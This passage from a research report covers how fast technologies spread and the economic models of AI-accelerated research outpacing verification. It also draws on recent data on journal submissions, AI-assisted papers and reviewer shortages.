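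Newer technologies spread faster. The average adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Catching up in adoption also coincided with economic growth. Japan adopted early steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as early as the United States. Its income per person rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 126% in 1980. An earlier version of the study, by Comin and Hobijn (2006), covered 21 countries and attributed the lags, where they mattered, largely to low education and a lack of openness to trade. It agrees with the OECD study about education but gives trade a larger role.

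The most recent estimates come from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their detailed results, in which the two technologies invented after 2000, 3G and 4G mobile networks, have average lags of 7 and 2 years. It seems to describe all the technologies invented from 1950 onward, which have an average lag of about 17 years, still a large fall from 50.

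### How much countries use what they adopt

A country can adopt a technology early and still use very little of it. Intensity of use measures how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity relative to the size of the economy. Fink and colleagues found that, on average, developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies. The table gives some of their estimates.

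| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The gap in use has had a large effect on incomes. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies and finds that poor countries caught up with rich ones in how early they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model based on the paper's estimates of how late countries adopted technologies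 and how much they used them reproduced about three quarters of that increase. Late adoption explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low use explained it in the twentieth.

Fink and colleagues see signs that this is changing, because developing economies match or exceed advanced ones in their use of mobile networks. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because it rests on data for 2G, 3G and 4G that count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. For the internet and personal computers, developing economies are still at about half the level of advanced ones or lower.

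AI tools have spread faster than any of these. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of worldwide traffic to generative AI at launch, and around 25% within a month. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had about 500 million users a month. Most countries are therefore unlikely to wait decades for access to an AI system. But a health ministry in a poor country that can ask a language model about a new drug still needs clinics, trained staff and a budget before patients benefit. Low use of a technology often reflects such shortages.

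All of these studies follow technologies rather than scientific findings. The owner of a tractor or telephone can easily tell whether it works, but a false claim about a gene can go unnoticed for years. The researchers also chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries eventually adopted widely. The data leave out inventions that spread and then proved useless, so the lags don't measure how well countries reject bad ideas.

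The data also come from a time when major new technologies were rare: thirty-one in two centuries, or about one every six or seven years. If AI produced dozens of comparable advances in a decade, they would compete for the same engineers, regulators and investment, and lags could lengthen again. AI could also shorten the lags by doing some of the engineering. We can't tell from the historical trend which effect would be larger, because it doesn't include a period of such rapid invention.

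### Why benefits come after adoption

Complementary investment is the spending on skills, equipment and reorganisation that a new idea needs before it yields benefits. Fink and colleagues give the example of the car, which needed roads, filling stations and repair shops as well as factories.

The best-known case is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Before electricity, a steam engine turned a long shaft that ran through the factory, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Managers had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole system had to run even if only a few machines were in use. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

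The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them, and owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still made money. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they passed half only around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to electric motors.

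*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why statistics can make such a period look worse than it is. If a firm assigns ten of its 100 workers to redesign its operations around a new technology, and its sales fall by 10% while its wage bill stays the same, its measured productivity falls. The ten workers are producing a better way of working, but national accounts mostly do not count that as output. Later the new methods raise sales, and because the accounts never recorded them as an investment, productivity seems to rise for no reason. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

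Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software would make American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than in the official figures. They inferred the size of these investments from firms' stock market values, a weakness because high share prices can also reflect monopoly power or investors' optimism.

Recent evidence on AI fits the early part of the curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI tended to lose productivity at first, and older firms lost the most, partly because they dropped some established management practices. Over a longer period, adopters tended to grow faster than other firms. The data predate ChatGPT, so they mostly concern uses such as predicting when a machine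 will fail.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a more current study, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Small early gains do not prove that large ones will follow. A technology with little to offer would produce the same survey answers, and researchers can distinguish the two cases only in later years. AI also differs from electric motors in that a firm can start using it without a new building. But AI-generated science requires complementary investments, many of them expensive, such as laboratories to test drug leads and more examiners for a regulator that receives twice as many applications. This spending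 can begin years before it produces any verified results.

### The 17 years from research to medical practice

In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients, usually to criticize the delay. The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which added up the delays in getting a study published, getting it into reviews and textbooks, and getting doctors to act on it. For the last stage, Balas and Boren used data on nine clinical procedures and counted a procedure as adopted when half of the suitable patients received it. They also estimated that only about 14% of original research ever benefits patients.

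Later work gives similar figures, but not all of them are comparable. Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 studies of such lags in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011). Three arrived at 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process. In *Revisiting time to translation* (2021), Khan, Chambers and Neta used one definition for five practices in cancer control, including mammography and vaccination against the human papillomavirus. The time from a landmark publication to use by half of the relevant people averaged 15 years and ranged from 13 to 21.

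A lag of 10 to 20 years is therefore a reasonable estimate for practices that eventually succeed, but it is not always 17 years. The length depends most on the starting point. The first covid vaccines took 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorisation. The technology behind two of them took 30 years, counted from the 1990 experiment in which mice made proteins from injected messenger RNA. Fink and colleagues found adoption lags for surgery that were also between 10 and 20 years, with 13 for heart surgery and 19 for liver transplants, although these run from invention to a country's first use and each comes from fewer than 20 countries.

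A delay can cost lives. In *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) combined the trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, adding them one at a time in the order they had appeared. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients were enough to show that the drug reduced deaths, but nobody combined the results for most of the next 15 years. By 1988, researchers had run 25 more trials with over 34,000 patients, which hardly changed the estimate.

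Delay can also protect people, because it gives scientists time to find errors. By waiting, drug companies could avoid most of the false gene links in Tranchero's study, but only because other scientists kept retesting them. Waiting 17 years does not make a finding safer to use if nobody tests it in that time.

AI could shorten some parts of the medical lag much more than others. An AI system could have redone the streptokinase calculation on the day each new trial appeared, which might have saved more than a decade. Researchers would still have had to enroll the first 2,432 patients and wait to find out whether they survived.

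## Economic models of cheap research and scarce checking

One slow step in a research project, such as the wait for results in a clinical trial, limits how much the whole project can speed up. Suppose a team needs ten weeks for each result, eight to produce it and two to check it. If AI makes production ten times faster and checking takes as long as before, each result takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 weeks, and the team completes about 3.6 times as many results. Even if production took no time, each result would still need two weeks of checking, so output could rise at most fivefold.

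Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The limit depends only on the share of time the slow step takes at the start. If checking takes 5% of the time, output can rise up to 20-fold, and if it takes half, output can only double.

The team in the example now spends 71% of its time on checking, up from 20%. Its members may feel that checking has taken over their jobs, but they complete 3.6 times as many checked results as before. A slow checking step by itself only reduces the gain from AI. Something else has to go wrong for AI research to leave the world with less reliable knowledge than before, and several economists have tried to work out what that might be.

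### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, generalises the slow-step arithmetic. He treats research as a large set of tasks, which a team with a fixed budget divides between people and machines. If machines become λ (lambda) times better at tasks that take up a share s of the budget, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s × (1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

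The parameter θ (theta) is negative and sets how much a weak task holds back the others. When θ is minus infinity, every result needs a fixed amount of each task, as in the ten-week example. When θ is closer to zero, a team can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. For instance, a team with many candidate results could check only the most promising ones.

The table applies the formula to a team that spends 80% of its budget on production and 20% on checking, where AI improves only production.

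| θ | Production 10 times better | 1,000 times better | Unlimited improvement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −∞ | 3.6 times the progress | 5.0 | 5 |
| −1 | 4.9 | 20 | 25 |
| −0.5 | 5.4 | 46 | 125 |

The value of θ hardly matters for a tenfold improvement but almost entirely determines the result for an enormous one. Jones links Amdahl's law to a θ of −1, because the law combines the speeds of a computer's parts in the same way. But a research team, unlike a computer, can use the money it saves on production to hire more checkers, so the limit in the middle row is 25 rather than five.

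The best evidence on θ comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found that θ was negative in all of them, typically about −1. But they measured how results varied with the people on a team, so the figure may not hold for machines. Jones also argues from the experience of his own field, economics. A computer does in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not improved at anything like that rate.

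Jones also finds that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With θ at −1, if machines of unlimited ability did a quarter of the research tasks people now do, progress would speed up at most fourfold. If they did 90%, the limit would be 225-fold. He expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work. This suggests that an AI system able to do part of the checking would be worth more than another large improvement in producing results.

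Not every model has such a limit. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. Taken literally, this model implies that a tenfold gain in generating ideas would raise scientific output tenfold even if testing did not improve. They still warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the gains for a long time. They also report a calculation by the economist Chad Jones that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise total output by only 50%. This follows from the same slow-step arithmetic, since 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5.

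All these formulas describe how much research gets done. They leave out the possibility that people will use results without checking them.

### When using a result is cheaper than checking it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put that possibility at the centre of their model. It covers the whole economy, not just science, and compares two costs for each task:

- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power
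- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time until the true outcome is known. It is milliseconds for a computer program that will not compile and years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the delay as a cost because whoever approved the work is responsible for any hidden error until it appears. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

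A firm gives a task to AI if that costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the work if checking costs less than it is willing to pay for safety. With invented numbers, 100 tasks might divide as follows.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI is cheaper than people | 35 | 25 |
| People are cheaper than AI | 15 | 25 |

AI can do 60 of the tasks economically, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference of 10 the measurability gap. The gap understates the problem because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but still do themselves from the 25 that AI does unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from those 25. People can afford to check 35 of the AI's 60 tasks, so the verifiable share of deployment is 58%.

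Firms may use the other 42% anyway. They benefit from the cheap work at once, while the cost of a mistake comes later and falls partly on other people. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as

(1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L

where L is the amount of work AI does, v is the verifiable share, and τ (tau) is alignment, meaning how closely the systems do what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is 1,000 units and τ is 0.9, about 42 units look useful but are not. If AI does ten times as much work and nothing else changes, the figure is about 420. Catalini and colleagues call this a hidden debt, because the economy appears to be doing well until the errors surface. Their examples include a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw. In science, the equivalent would be unsafe uptake, such as a series of studies that all rely on one false prediction.

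They expect the gap to widen. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but checking depends on experienced people, who learn partly by doing routine work. If AI does that work, fewer juniors become experts. Experts' corrections to an AI system also become training data that helps it take over more of their tasks.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, having AI do the checking appears to lower its cost but causes AI systems to drift further from what people want, because the system that checks the work has the same blind spots as the one that did it. They assume this drift is large and do not derive it. That assumption seems reasonable for two similar language models, but much less so for a proof checker such as Lean, which works completely differently from the language model that wrote the proof.

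The model also treats unchecked work as adding nothing to useful output. Tranchero's study suggests otherwise, since some of the predicted genetic links that companies pursued without expert knowledge were real.

The prediction that the gap will widen therefore depends on computing power continuing to grow while feedback delays and human expertise do not improve. Catalini and colleagues describe the outcome as a race. Better monitoring could narrow the gap by revealing errors sooner, and realistic simulations could narrow it by training new experts.

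### How cheaper papers can reduce verified knowledge

A journal editor has a further difficulty, which is to decide which papers deserve the reviewers' time before anyone has reviewed them. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, builds a model of peer review around this problem. It involves three groups:

- Researchers know how good their own projects are, but the editor does not. Each researcher chooses how ambitious a paper to write, and the editor can see its scope.
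- The editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. The aim is to get as much verified knowledge as possible, meaning the expected scientific contribution that review establishes.
- Reviewers are volunteers. They give more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more.

Ambitious papers have traditionally taken a lot of work. Strong researchers find the work worthwhile because their claims are more likely to survive close examination. Weak researchers usually do not, so editors can infer something about a paper's quality from its scope.

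Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak researcher gains 4 from having a modest paper reviewed and would gain 7 from the deeper review that ambitious papers receive. If the ambitious paper takes 5 more in effort, measured on the same scale, she will write the modest one. If AI cuts the extra effort to 1, she gains 2 by switching. She then looks like a strong researcher, and reviewers spend time on work that is unlikely to hold up.

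The editor can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers, but then reviewers have more material to check. The editor can also make imitation less rewarding by having reviewers examine ambitious papers less closely or modest ones more closely, but either change moves their attention away from the best work. Achim proves that, as production gets cheaper, preserving any fixed difference in reward eventually requires more reviewer time than any finite supply can provide.

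Past some level of technology, further advances therefore produce no more verified knowledge from the same number of reviewer hours, even under the best editorial policy, and they may produce less. Reviewers who see their time achieving less offer fewer hours, which increases the loss. In one version of the model, if 10% more reviewer time would add 5% to verified knowledge, this withdrawal increases a 6% loss to 8%.

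The decline can level off if the editor ends up treating all papers alike. Under additional assumptions, it continues as long as the resources needed to produce a paper keep falling. Before the threshold, needing fewer resources can help, because more researchers can do work worth reviewing.

The loss in the model comes from the editor's inability to see quality. A flood of submissions can't be the cause, because the number of researchers is fixed and each submits one paper. Achim shows that if the editor could observe quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time, and could increase both.

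This contrast may be the paper's most useful result. Achim's argument applies more strongly to biology than to formal mathematics, because an editor can see that a machine-checked proof is correct and has only to judge whether it is important, while a plausible account of a biology experiment may still be wrong.

Several of the model's other assumptions are questionable. In the model, AI makes papers easier to produce but not easier to review. The model also assumes that AI leaves the quality of each researcher's projects unchanged, whereas real AI systems might turn some weak projects into good ones. The editor judges quality only by a paper's scope, but real editors can often look at an author's earlier work, data or code. Relaxing any of these assumptions would probably weaken the bottleneck. However, Achim also treats reviewers and researchers as separate people, and he notes that the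 problem would be worse if the same people could stop reviewing to write more papers.

In the model, a fall in the amount of verified knowledge does not necessarily make society worse off. Cheaper production also saves researchers time and money on their papers, so the overall effect can go either way.

### The feedback loop in peer review

Authors do some of the sorting themselves when they decide where to send a paper. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, study what happens when they become less selective. In their basic model, a prestigious journal has room for a fixed number of papers, and authors have a rough idea of how good their own papers are. Submitting has a cost, which includes the delay if the journal says no. An author submits if

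chance of acceptance > cost of submitting ÷ value of publication

If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, authors submit whenever their chance of acceptance is above 20%. If it is worth ten times the cost, the threshold falls to 10%.

When reviewers are accurate, researchers with weak papers have little hope of acceptance and send them elsewhere. If submissions rise, editors have to ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones, so reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so more researchers submit them, and the load on reviewers rises again.

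In the examples that Bergstrom and Gross plot, the loop amplifies an initial rise in submissions and then settles at a new balance. After a temporary surge ends, reviews can stay less accurate for a while, which keeps submissions high.

Having more journals adds to reviewers' load, because authors can send a rejected paper to the next one. Bergstrom and Gross illustrate this with an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. Only the best papers are submitted and all of them are eventually published, so the reviewers' work serves only to discourage authors from submitting weaker papers.

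AI does not appear in their equations, but it would fit as a reduction in the cost of submitting. Only the ratio of this cost to the value of publication matters, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the value. AI might reduce the cost less than expected, because part of it is the wait for a decision, which faster writing does not shorten. The model also gives each author one paper of fixed quality, so it leaves out the most direct effect of AI, which is that authors can write more papers.

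In other models, more submissions are not always harmful. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes one in which extra submissions improve a journal up to a saturation point, because the editor has more to choose from, and make it worse after that. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community in which new researchers also review papers. Growth in the number of researchers left the load per reviewer almost unchanged, at 2.07 reviews each in the tenth year with growth and 2.25 without. Submissions rose much more when rejected papers could be resubmitted, and growth and resubmission together added more papers than the sum of their separate effects. An AI-driven increase is more like resubmission than population growth, because it adds papers without adding reviewers.

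### Remedies that the models examine

Economists' standard answer is to charge submission fees. In Achim's model, a fee that rises with a paper's scope can deter imitation as the effort of writing used to. In his example with one weak and one strong type of researcher, such a fee restores the outcome the editor would get if quality were observable, provided papers take little enough effort to produce. A flat fee cannot do this because it is the same for modest and ambitious papers, so it only discourages some people from submitting at all. Submission fees are uncommon in practice, and most are flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged a fee, typically $143.

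Bergstrom and Gross are more sceptical of fees, which favour authors at wealthy institutions. They also suspect that if only one journal raised the cost of submitting, it would lose its best authors to competitors, since good papers have a fair chance of acceptance anywhere.

Quotas limit how many papers each person may submit. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models both voluntary and compulsory limits. If review accuracy falls quickly enough as the load rises, losing a few papers at random does less harm than the mistakes of overworked reviewers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that quotas would bring marginal relief at best to machine-learning conferences. Authors who reached their limit would take their names off their less important papers and let their co-authors submit them. Quotas also don't address the problem in Achim's model, where everyone already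 submits only one paper.

Better initial screening has more support. In Bergstrom and Gross's model of a single journal, letting the editor reject weak papers without review benefited authors, readers and reviewers in the cases they examined, and the benefit grew with the editor's accuracy. But journals that share a pool of reviewers have less reason to screen this way, because each gets the full value of a review it requests, while the harm from tiring the reviewer is spread across all of them.

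*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes a different first stage, in which researchers who have submitted papers rank short summaries of other people's papers. Each researcher can rank ten summaries in about an hour, and twenty people see each summary. In the paper's model, this works even when the individual judgements are poor. If ranking by summary is twice as noisy as a full review, the system still accepts 90.5% of papers whose true quality puts them between the top 3% and the top 10%. If it is three times as noisy, the system accepts 85.8% of them. Nobody has measured how noisy such ranking is in practice.

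The proposal works because twenty people's errors tend to cancel out, but they will not if everyone makes the same error, as the reviewers in the *BMJ* test tended to. A well-written AI summary of an unsound paper might mislead all twenty sorters. Authors could also rank their rivals low, although organisers can prevent this by having them rank only papers from outside their own group.

Faster checking addresses the shortage most directly. Achim shows that if each review takes less time, verified knowledge and reviewer hours either rise or stay the same, and that the same holds if the editor starts with better information about quality. He suggests automating checks of calculations, code and formal proofs, which would leave people to judge novelty and importance. In Jones's model, this would speed up the task that limits everything else. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this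 checking AI can do reliably, and Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies wherever the checker resembles the author.

Journals could also pay their reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross point out that because reviewing is unpaid, journals can't attract more labour in the usual way, by raising wages. They cite recent trials in which modest payments sped up reviews. But people who now review out of duty may decide that the fee is too small to bother with. Achim examines a market in which researchers buy reviewers' time. In that market, cheaper production increases the net benefit to society, but he notes that a journal can pay for reviewers' hours much more easily than for careful work.

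Bergstrom and Gross suggest less expensive steps, such as sending fewer revised papers back to reviewers and passing a rejected paper's reviews on to the next journal. These would save reviewers' time even if none of the models is right about AI.

### What a model can establish

Achim's paper proves, under the assumptions of its model, that a perfectly run journal can verify less knowledge because papers have become easier to write, even if submissions do not increase. This possibility was not obvious before, and the paper also identifies the conditions it requires. But the theorems give only the direction of the change and do not establish where the threshold lies, whether any journal has reached it or how large the loss would be.

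The models make different predictions, which helps in deciding what to measure. If Bergstrom and Gross are right, less accurate reviews should attract more papers with little chance of acceptance. If Achim's mechanism is at work, reviewers should become less willing to help even where the number of papers per reviewer is steady, and a paper's ambition should become a worse guide to its quality. Catalini and colleagues' model implies that unchecked use will be most common where errors take years to appear, as in medicine, and least common where they appear immediately.

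### Testing the forecast of a 30,000-fold gap

None of these models predicts how quickly output will outrun checking. Mo's forecast of 250-fold to 30,000-fold growth in five years can be reproduced from estimates by the research organisation METR, which found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Doubling every four months gives 15 doublings in five years, or 32,768-fold growth. Doubling every seven months gives about 8.6 doublings, or roughly 380-fold growth, which Mo rounds down to eight doublings, or 256-fold.

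The next table divides the growth in output by various rates of growth in checking, to show how much the result depends on assuming that human checking stays constant.

| Growth in checking capacity | Gap after five years, if output doubles every seven months | If output doubles every four months |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 380 times as large | 32,768 |
| Doubles every two years | 67 | 5,793 |
| Doubles every year | 12 | 1,024 |
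| Doubles as fast as output | No change | No change |

Checking capacity can grow, as it did at NeurIPS. The advances that let AI agents complete longer tasks may also let them carry out longer checks. The two rates would then be linked, and the bottom row could be more realistic than the top one. The top row is more realistic in fields where checking means waiting for patients or growing cells.

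A more basic problem is that task length doesn't measure the number of results, which depends on how many agents people run, what they ask the agents to do and how much the agents cost. An agent that progresses from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take 16 hours has not produced 16 times as many findings. It may have completed one larger project, and METR's measure allows it to fail at half of its attempts.

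Counting agents instead gives a larger number. If the number of AI "researchers" grew 25-fold a year, as Forethought estimated it could, there would be almost ten million times as many after five years. This isn't a count of results either, because many of the agents might duplicate one another's work or wait for the same laboratory equipment. The two measures of AI's growth both look reasonable but differ by a factor of 300 or more, so neither is much help in estimating how many findings need checking.

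Journal submissions are a better measure, though they miss results that nobody writes up and include papers with nothing new. Achim cites company reports that submissions rose by about 20% at Elsevier and more than 30% at Springer Nature in 2025. Over five years, annual growth of 20% would multiply submissions by about 2.5, and annual growth of 30% would multiply them by about 3.7.

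## Submission and review records since AI began writing papers

The growth in submissions that Elsevier and Springer Nature reported for 2025 was far faster than in the past. Achim cites an estimate that scientific publishing grew by about 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Submissions to MDPI, an open-access publisher, and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, grew less than those to Elsevier and Springer Nature, but still much faster than that.

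| | Submissions in 2024 | Submissions in 2025 | Increase | Articles published in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | over 4.2 million | about 20% | over 795,000 |
| Springer Nature | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | over 30% | 539,000 |
| MDPI | about 600,000 | over 669,000 | 12% | 261,576 |
| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14% | not a journal |

Most of the extra submissions did not become extra articles. Springer Nature published 482,000 articles in 2024, according to Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*. In 2025 it received about 800,000 more manuscripts than in 2024 but published only 57,000 more articles. Elsevier published about one article for every five submissions, based on the total in *Corporate Responsibility*, a report from its parent company, RELX. MDPI published nearly two for every five and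 hired 1,700 more staff, according to Research Information's *MDPI reports 12 per cent rise in submissions in 2025 annual results*.

The gap at Elsevier has since widened. RELX's *first half results 2025 transcript* (2025) reports that submissions grew by over 20% and published articles by 10%. RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reports that submissions were still growing by over 20%, but articles by only 7%, the company's long-term average. Chief executive Erik Engstrom told investors that Elsevier was deliberately publishing a smaller share of what it received, and that he expected growth in submissions to slow to the low double digits.

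These totals count a manuscript twice if one journal rejects it and the author sends it to another. If authors keep submitting each paper until a journal accepts it, a fall in the acceptance rate from one in four to one in five raises the average number of submissions per paper from four to five. Total submissions then rise by 25% even if authors write no more papers than before. Authors can also switch publishers. Engstrom thought that worries about research integrity might be sending some authors to Elsevier's better-known journals.

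arXiv's figures avoid most of this double counting, because authors normally post a paper there only once. Kat Boboris of arXiv gave the numbers for three Septembers in an October announcement (Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*): 9,869 submissions in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Since arXiv grew by only 14% in 2025, most of the recent increase must have come in 2026. Journals may not have felt all of it yet.

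### What changed when researchers started using AI

The number of researchers is growing too, so rising totals don't show that AI is the cause. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for AI's effect on individual authors. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. Of these, 1.2 million were on arXiv, 221,000 on the biology server bioRxiv and 676,000 on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

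Few of these authors recorded whether they had used AI, so the researchers had to detect it. They took abstracts from before 2023, when almost nobody had used ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They compared the two versions to find which words the model tended to use more often. They scored later abstracts by how closely the mix of words resembled the model's, and treated a paper as AI-assisted if its score passed a threshold.

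Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as an AI user from the author's first AI-assisted paper onward. They compared each user's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no AI-assisted papers. In a hypothetical example, if AI users went from 10 papers a year to 15 while the comparison group went from 10 to 11, the effect would be about 36%, because 15 is 36% more than 11. The researchers excluded papers in the main branches of AI research, where a boom in the subject could have produced the same pattern.

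AI use was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase is often quoted as 24% to 89%, which is the range across servers and groups of authors. The lowest figure is for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, and the highest is for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern makes sense if the main benefit was help with writing in English.

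The study also tested whether complex writing was still a sign of good research. It measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared with promotional language, and with reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

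Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes submissions "sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there". In Achim's model, a journal that receives such submissions spends more of its reviewers' time on weak work.

### How far to trust the study

The estimate of extra output may be too high for two reasons. The study can date an author's first use of AI only from a paper the author posted, so people tend to enter the group of users when they are already productive. People who post more papers also give the detector more chances to make a mistake. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem, and also that people who chose to use AI may have differed from those who did not.

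The detector analyzed only abstracts and could not identify which co-author had used AI. It also missed many authors who heavily edited the AI's text, which put them in the comparison group. The AI-assisted group therefore probably contains many authors who left the model's wording mostly unchanged, so the reversal may mean that complex prose is a warning sign of careless AI use rather than of AI use in general.

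Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. A preprint from spring 2024 had only weeks or months to be published, although the analysis adjusted for posting month and field. Reviewers who dislike prose that reads like AI may also mark down sound research. The ICLR scores do not avoid this problem, because they come from reviewers too.

The reversal is still fairly convincing, since it appeared on all three servers and with several measures of writing. The size of the productivity gain is less certain, and the estimate is for old models. A 36% increase in output from every arXiv author would not explain the doubling of submissions between 2024 and 2026, so either newer models must have had a larger effect or many more people must have started submitting. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author across open-access repositories, which at least partly supports the first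 explanation.

AI users were 12% more likely than other authors to cite books, and they cited slightly newer and less famous papers. Carelessness would not predict these differences, and at least some AI users seem to have used it to find work they would otherwise have missed.

### The increase at one journal

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) summarises an analysis by the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* (Gartenberg and colleagues, 2026). Submissions to the journal rose 42% after ChatGPT became available, and the editors attributed almost all of the increase to manuscripts written largely by AI. They warn that AI, combined with the pressure to publish, is increasing the quantity of research rather than its quality.

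This is stronger evidence than a publisher's total because it separates the growth by type of manuscript. However, it comes from one journal, and AI-detection software can identify who wrote the sentences but not who did the research. A manuscript that AI wrote up from a careful two-year field study would count the same as one that AI invented. Some authors would also have submitted the same study without AI, but later or in worse English.

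AI writing has become much more common since the preprint study's data ended in June 2024. In an analysis cited by Lu and colleagues, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham counted economics papers with at least one passage that a detector classified as AI-written. Their share rose from almost zero in 2022 to about a quarter of working papers at the National Bureau of Economic Research and nearly half of economics papers on arXiv, and the rise sped up in 2025. AI text is now so common that editors can infer little from it about whether a paper is weak.

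### Finding reviewers

Silverchair, whose software many journals use to manage submissions, found that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. An editor who needs two reviewers now has to send about nine invitations instead of five.

The total amount of reviewing may have held steady or even grown despite these falling percentages, because the number of invitations more than doubled over the period that Silverchair studied. At these rates, 100 invitations would have produced 43 reviewers in 2018, and 200 would have produced 44 in 2024. The clearest burden falls on editors, who must send about twice as many invitations to find each reviewer, and on authors, who may wait longer as a result.

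The decline also started long before ChatGPT, so AI did not create the shortage, though it may have made it worse. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Reviewer recruitment can outpace submissions. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, tripled its review committee while its submissions doubled, so it had 50% more committee members per paper than the year before. Large conferences can ask thousands of their own authors to review, while a journal in a small field may have only a few dozen people to choose from.

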